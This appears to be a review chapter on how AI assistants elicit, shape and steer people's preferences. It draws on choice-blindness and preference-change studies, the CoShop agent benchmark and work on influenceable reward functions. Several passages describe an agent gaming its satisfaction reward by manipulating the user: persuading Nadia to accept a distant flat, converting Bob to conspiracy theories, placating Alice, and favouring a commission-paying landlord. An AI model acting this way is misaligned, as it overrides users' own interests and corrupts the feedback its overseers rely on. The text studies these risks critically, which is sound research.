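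Others doubt that larger menus always help. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a shopper, loosely based on a real experiment, who picks strawberry jam when there is one other flavour but buys nothing when there are thirty. *Taking psychology seriously*, which starts from a psychological theory of motivation, calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but says it makes too little use of what psychologists know.

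Sugden answers the complaint about ranking by saying that he is addressing individual citizens, not advising a planner. He wants to show each citizen that an arrangement is in her interest, and he thinks everyone can see that having more opportunity is in their continuing interest. That is a reasonable test for the rules under which agents operate, such as whether people can cancel them, but it offers almost no help with a decision that Nadia has already handed over.

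### Doing the job of an assistant well

Developers usually try to build AI systems that satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that each system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task, and a general assistant would try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

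One reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give is that preferences may be incomplete. Their example is a person who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country where she would be secure but have no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations that can leave options unranked, such as a range of numbers for each option or a separate score for each thing the person values. The agent could then recognise that choosing between A and B is hard for Nadia, instead of reporting that B scores 0.03 higher.

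They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out the information an agent most needs when it meets a new option. Suppose Nadia likes B because she has to collect her daughter from nursery by six. A new flat might be only 20 minutes from her office, but on a line where trains often run late. An agent that had learned only how much she would pay for a shorter commute would recommend the flat, while one that knew about the nursery deadline would not.

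Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates each option by several separate standards, such as cost, comfort and time with her family. She then weighs these against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally she acts. The way the options are framed could affect how she weighs the standards without changing what she cares about. The researchers think it is fine for a system to learn a single score for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such tradeoffs, but a mistake for an assistant that deals with a person's whole life, since her preferences will change over time and differ between contexts. Charging a car is probably one of the narrow tasks.

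A fair objection is that "be a good assistant" doesn't settle which flat to rent, since two excellent human assistants might choose differently. If the agent decides by considering what Nadia would want, it is inferring preferences again, and otherwise it may impose other people's ideas on her. The negotiation could make this worse, because agents' behaviour also affects landlords and letting websites, who would want a say in the rules.

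The best reply is that a role can govern how the agent acts even when it doesn't determine the result. We expect a human letting agent to disclose who pays her commission, tell clients when their instructions conflict, and avoid signing a long lease based on a guess. She can do all this without knowing how much a client values an hour of their time. Preferences still matter, since a letting agent who kept offering flat C to Nadia would be bad at her job.

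Suppose both landlords want an answer by six this evening, and Nadia is on a long flight. If she could leave flat A at a month's notice but flat B required a year's lease, a careful assistant would probably take A, because she could more easily undo the decision. Bernheim and Rangel would not object if these were the same flats she had considered. But the notice period is a feature of the flat, and she might have answered differently if she had known about it. Sugden's standard wouldn't rank the two, because taking A keeps her free to move but loses her the chance of B. If both leases ran for a year, only purification would give the assistant a definite answer, and the assistant's designer would first have to decide which of Nadia's answers was the mistake.

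## Helping people form preferences and steering them

Nadia may have been working out how much a shorter journey was worth to her while the agent was asking her questions. These could have helped her decide, but they could also have pushed her towards one of the flats. If people form preferences as they answer, the questions can influence those preferences, and the effects may last beyond the conversation.

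### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then showed people the photograph they had picked and asked them to explain the choice, but sometimes secretly swapped in the other one. People noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and they often gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. This is called *choice blindness*. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, repeated the test in a supermarket. Shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again after the experimenters had switched the containers' contents. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extended the method to investments and pensions.

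Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, found that people became more likely to choose a face later if the experimenters had falsely led them to believe they had already picked it. This change in preference matters more to an allocator than whether people notice that their chosen face was swapped for another, since someone who misses the swap may just have a poor memory for faces.

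That effect may be brief. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment with 32 people in Singapore, who noticed 17% of the swaps at the time. Later that day, participants rated every face. They rated the face they had chosen above the one they had rejected by 0.68 standard deviations if they had only made a choice, 0.91 if they had also explained their real choice, and 0.38 if they had faced a swap. About 16 days later, 25 of them rated the faces again, and all three gaps were between 0.54 and 0.58.

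Changes to political opinions lasted longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people in Sweden marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as free homework help for all pupils. The tablet secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and the experimenter then went over four answers with them, including those two. Participants could correct any answer, but they accepted 52% of the altered ones as their own. A week later, 41% of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side from the person's original answer.

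Participants had been less confident about the altered answers they didn't correct, so they might have changed their minds about some of them anyway. Because the researchers chose which answers to alter at random, it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones. After a week, participants had switched sides on about 26% of altered answers and 12% of unaltered ones, so altering an answer accounts for a lasting switch in roughly one case in seven.

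Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the other half also had to give reasons. When people accepted an altered answer, giving reasons moved their next rating about ten points further on a 100-point scale. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. An AI interviewer could cause this kind of change by accident. If it wrongly noted that Nadia preferred flat A and then asked her why, she might give good reasons and come to believe them.

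### Liking what one has chosen

People may also change their preferences after a choice they really did make. In an experiment that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists long took this as proof that choosing changes what people like.

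Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same result could appear even if nobody's tastes changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 8 for one poster and 6 for another, but she rates them a little carelessly and gives both a 7. When she has to choose, she will probably take the first poster. Her second ratings will, on average, be 8 and 6. The chosen poster has gained a point and the rejected one has lost one, but only because her choice revealed a difference her first ratings had missed.

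Chen and Risen proposed a comparison group that rates everything twice before choosing. A choice can't affect ratings already given, so any apparent change in this group comes from the flaw, and they found such a change. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the mathematical proof behind the criticism was wrong as stated, though they recovered part of it. The results from the comparison group don't depend on the proof.

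Another solution is to make sure that the choice reveals nothing about existing preferences. Tali Sharot and two colleagues told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names flashed up too briefly to read. The screen actually showed nonsense letters, and the experimenters decided which destination each person had "chosen". People liked a destination more after they thought they had chosen it, but their ratings did not change when a computer openly chose for them.

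*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four experiments that avoided the flaw and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of experiments with the old design. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) covered 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. It found an effect of 0.40 and no sign that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that someone who has made a choice will show a bigger shift than someone who has not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

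It is less clear how long the shift lasts. One study reported that it was still there three years later, but Izuma and Murayama note that the study did not report a significant difference from the comparison condition by then.

Economists have also looked for the effect with real money. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, gave people eight choices between a lottery and another that was plainly better or plainly worse, which let the experimenters control what people chose without deceiving them. Participants then chose between the original lotteries and new ones. The 298 people who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times out of eight, and the 288 who had earlier rejected them picked them 6.02 times. This is good evidence that an obvious choice between lotteries doesn't change preferences. But nobody had to weigh one advantage against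 another, which is when people seem most likely to be forming a preference. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also found no effect after specifically asking participants to compare the items, so it isn't settled whether even ordinary choices change preferences.

### Why satisfied people do not prove that a system chose well

Developers often judge an assignment by asking people whether they like what they got, but this can mislead them. In Knetsch's experiment, most people kept whichever gift he gave them, a mug or a chocolate bar, so a planner who looked only at how few had swapped would wrongly conclude that she had matched gifts to people very well.

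The agent could make the same mistake with Nadia. If she would rate either flat 8 out of 10 after living in it for a year, the agent will record a success whichever it rents. The agent would learn more from satisfaction ratings if it randomly assigned A or B to clients who found both flats acceptable. The ratings are also more useful for comparing two systems than for judging one. The students who were happier with Course Match than with the old auction presumably had the same chance to grow fond of their timetables under both.

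Asking for approval could make satisfaction even less informative. In the experiment with holiday destinations, people's liking rose only when they believed they had chosen. If the same is true of flats, a client who clicks "accept" on her agent's proposal may like the flat more because she believes she chose it. An agent that asked for approval would then get better reviews than one that did not, even if both rented the same flats. There are good reasons to ask for approval, but the better reviews would not be evidence that the agent had inferred more accurately what its clients wanted.

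### Building a preference properly

If every procedure influences people, designers can at least set standards for how people form their preferences. In 1999 John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed a *building code* for preferences. They would judge a valuation by how the person reached it, much as an inspector checks that a new house was built properly because there is no original to compare it with. The person should understand what they are valuing, consider enough of what matters to them, and face the tradeoffs.

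Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had already described a procedure for public decisions, such as how much to spend on protecting a river. It borrows from multi-attribute utility theory, a method for dividing a complicated decision into smaller ones, and has four steps:

1. Set out the problem, including what matters to the people affected and what each option would do about it.
2. Ask people to value each of those effects separately and to weigh them against one another.
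3. Combine the answers into a total and, since cost is one of the things being weighed, convert it into money.
4. Change the weights and assumptions to see whether the conclusion survives.

An agent could take Nadia through the same steps. Suppose she decides that only rent and travel matter. The agent asks how much she cares about cutting the journey from 90 minutes to 25, compared with cutting the rent from £1,300 to £1,050. She gives the first change 100 points and the second 70. Each minute is then worth 100/65 = 1.54 points, and each pound 70/250 = 0.28 points. Flat B saves 25 minutes compared with A, so its shorter journey is worth

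25 × 1.54 / 0.28 ≈ £137 a month

That is less than the extra £200 in rent, so the agent should rent A. The last step shows that B would be the better choice only if she gave the saving in rent fewer than about 48 points. She doesn't need to know whether 70 is exactly right, as long as she is sure that saving £250 matters at least half as much to her as saving 65 minutes.

This is much better than a single question about price, because Nadia can see where the answer came from and object to any part of it. But the agent that draws up the list still affects what she thinks about. If it divided travel into crowding, delays and time away from home, she might give travel more weight overall. Checking against the building code can reveal careless construction, but two careful procedures could still give her different rates.

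### Teaching a shopper what to look for

Even a careful procedure fails if the person doesn't know enough to answer. Someone buying her first hiking boots can't say how deep she wants the lugs, the ridges on the sole, if she has never heard of them. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, built a model of such people called CoPref. It borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of feature:

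- *Search features*, such as price and size. The user already has a view, and the agent only has to ask.
- *Experience features*, such as a style of neckline that she will recognise as right when she sees it. The agent has to show her examples.
- *Credence features*, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell. She needs an explanation before she can care either way.

The same feature can be of different kinds for different people. In a small study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and considered ten features. Everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. After seeing examples, people stated a preference in 85% of cases, and after an explanation, in 75%. However, the researchers counted any preference a person typed. They didn't check whether that person would give the same answer a week later or be happier with the sweater.

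CoShop, a test for AI agents, is based on this model. Each simulated user has one target item in a catalogue of clothes, films or books, but at first knows only a few of the features she wants. The agent can talk to her for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. She picks one using only the preferences she has formed by then, and the pair succeed if it is the target.

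The highest scores among the five models tested were 56% for clothes, from GPT-5.2, and 46% for films and 20% for books, both from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The models were reasonably good at searching. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the user's complete preferences at the start, it found the right item 94% of the time, compared with 28% for the pair after a conversation. GPT-5.2's average fell from 57% when questions alone could reveal everything to 28% when users also needed examples and explanations.

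Saracay and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to how little the users learned. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they never volunteered explanations of technical features. They also described their examples incompletely, often repeating what the user had already asked for. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm something they had already made clear. Stronger models released since then may teach better.

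The simulated users and the test are based on the same theory, so a high score would show that an agent had followed the theory, not that real shoppers learn this way. The program sorted features using statistics about each person's past purchases, with the odd result that all 100 simulated readers needed an explanation before they could have a preference about a book's author. Another program, which identified the features an agent's questions were about, was right only 74% of the time.

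CoPref also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that an agent can change what a user wants. Its name stands for "co-constructed preferences", but each user has a target from the outset and never changes her mind about a feature. An agent can only help her discover that target or fail to, so researchers can't use CoShop to distinguish an agent that teaches users well from one that is good at persuading them to want something else.

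### An agent that gains by changing its user

Suppose an agent earns one point for each point of satisfaction that Nadia reports every month, on a scale from 0 to 10. If it keeps finding her flats with reasonable journeys, she reports 6 a month. Or it could put her in a cheap flat far from work and spend the first month persuading her that long train rides are a fine time to read. She reports 3 that month and 9 in every later month. Over *n* months, the agent earns

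finding better flats: 6*n*

persuading her: 3 + 9(*n* − 1) = 9*n* − 6

Persuasion earns more points if *n* is greater than 2, and over a year it earns 102 instead of 72. By Nadia's original standards, though, each month in the distant flat is worth only 3 points, or 36 for the year. Training can favour whatever earns the most points, so the agent can learn to manipulate her without anyone designing it to.

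*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Reinforcement learning usually scores everything a system does with one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who scores this at −100 at first but at +100 each time once he has become a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximizes the total of the scores he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

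The same numbers could also apply to a piano teacher whose pupil hates the first lesson and loves the rest. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story like this can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. So no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish help from steering.

They compare eight goals that a developer might give a system and find a weakness in each.

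| What the system tries to maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Her satisfaction at each moment, by her preferences at that moment | It can gain by making her easier to satisfy. |
| The whole period, by her preferences at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing. |
| The whole period, by her preferences at the start | It can hold her to views she has outgrown. |
| The whole period, by the preferences she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on those preferences. |
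| Her satisfaction at each moment, but only if her preferences change as they would have without the system | It may be able to do almost nothing. |
| Her satisfaction right now, ignoring the future | It can favour clickbait, which she enjoys once and then resents. |
| The whole period, by preferences that somebody has picked as the right ones | Somebody has to pick them. |
| An outcome at least as good as doing nothing, by every set of preferences she could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only plan that qualifies. |

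A system that serves someone's initial preferences can still change them, even though it gets no credit for doing so, which makes this approach less safe than it might seem. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he was unhappy.

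Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this work. They start from three claims: that people have several layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting values, that these change over time, and that people construct them through interaction. They conclude that developers should govern how an AI system influences people's preferences, since it can't avoid doing so. The system would try to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

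- It should not set her short-term wants against her deeper commitments.
- She should endorse the result when she looks back on it.
- It should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The limits are meant to cover one another's gaps. A system could win Nadia's later endorsement by changing her, but the third limit restricts how much it may change her. To measure this, Kanwal and Tran compare her preferences at each moment with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no system or a human tutor. They then add up the gaps:

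total influence = gap in month 1 + gap in month 2 + … + gap in month *T*

This means an agent can break the limit after it has stopped influencing someone. Suppose an agent leads Nadia in the first month to value an hour of travel at £3 less, and she never changes her mind again. The total grows by 3 every month, so with a budget of 30 the agent would break the limit in the eleventh month, ten months after it last influenced her. They also cap the gap at any one moment and describe this as a limit on speed, but a cap of £3 would let the agent make the whole change overnight.

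Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure preferences, what baseline to use and how much influence to allow. The limit on false beliefs is the easiest to accept, but an agent could respect it fully and still steer Nadia by choosing which true facts to mention first.

### Where help becomes steering

Suppose the agent tells Nadia that trains on one line are often late, and she crosses a flat off her list. Now suppose flat A's landlord pays the agent a commission, so it asks her what she likes about A before it asks what she dislikes. Most people would call the first case help and the second steering, even if everything the agent says in both is true.

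Disclosure distinguishes helping from steering quite well. An agent can tell Nadia that it is pointing out delays without losing the effect, but it has an obvious reason to hide the commission. The choice blindness experiments also depended on secrecy, since people wouldn't defend an answer they knew had been swapped. But disclosure doesn't undo an influence. According to query theory, people think of more reasons in response to the first question than the second, and Nadia can't correct for this effect if she doesn't know how large it is.

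Agreement across several procedures is a good check on whether a preference depends on how the question was asked, but it doesn't rule out persuasion. Nadia's price, choice and ranking could all favour A because someone persuaded her to prefer it. Once Bob believes in the conspiracy, his choices, rankings and prices will all reflect that belief.

A person's later endorsement can't settle whether a system helped them form a preference or steered them, even though relying on it leaves the verdict to the person. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant soothes her worries about her health, because that makes her more satisfied than nagging would. She ends up eating badly and is truly content, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start. Her original wishes can't settle the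 question either, since people are entitled to change their minds.

A developer could learn more from people's later approval by influencing different groups in opposite directions. For example, an agent could present the case for flat A first to half of its clients and the case for flat B first to the other half. If 85% of each group later approved of the flat they had heard about first, their approval would show only that the order influenced them. If most people in both groups came to prefer B after trying both flats, that would be much better evidence that B suited them.

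Being able to reverse a decision limits the damage from a mistake, so it is valuable even when nobody can say whether an influence was legitimate. However, Nadia can end a lease more easily than she can recover her old opinion of train journeys. If an agent has changed what she wants, she won't want to reverse the decision. Reversibility therefore protects her better from an agent that has misunderstood her than from one that has persuaded her.

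### Safeguards and how well they have been tested

Asking about a preference in two ways takes little effort, and decades of experiments on preference reversals show that it finds conflicts. It works less well if the first answer affects the second. For example, someone who has just defended a limit of £120 may feel bound by it when she sees the flats. The agent can reduce this problem by varying which question comes first and putting other questions in between. The reversal experiments tested whether people's answers conflict, but not whether an agent that looked for conflicts would make better decisions for them.

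One study has directly tested having AI agents show people real options. In CoShop, Saracay and colleagues replaced the models' descriptions of their examples with full catalogue descriptions. With GPT-4.1 mini, this raised the share of possible preferences that users formed from 44% to 61%, and the success rate from 36% to 46%. Giving the models a user's past ratings did not clearly help. The users were simulated, and nobody had an interest in selling them anything. A real agent could make one flat look better by showing it next to another that is slightly worse in every way, so somebody independent should choose the examples. The agent should also show the main options together, for the same reason that researchers wanted German universities to send their early offers on one date.

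The support for holding back when a person's answers conflict is mostly formal. Carroll and colleagues' last goal guarantees that the person is never worse off than with no system, by any of the preferences she could come to have, but it may stop the system from doing anything. The guarantee also doesn't prevent losses from waiting, since both of Nadia's flats may be gone by the evening. A sensible agent would hold back more when a decision is hard to undo, but it would first have to detect the conflict. *Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,000 test cases in which a user's preference is either stable or tied to the situation, and one of its tasks is to resolve the ambiguity. Such tests can show whether a model detects its own uncertainty, but not whether its caution leaves people better off.

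Trial and exchange can correct mistakes that no interview would find, but the endowment effect makes people slow to use a right to exchange. An agent that offered returns and saw few of them could easily infer that it had chosen well. Knetsch's and List's experiments did not test exchange as a check on an AI agent. It would be better to let people try both options before choosing, with neither as the default. Nadia could commute from each flat for a few days, tossing a coin to decide which to try first, before signing a lease.
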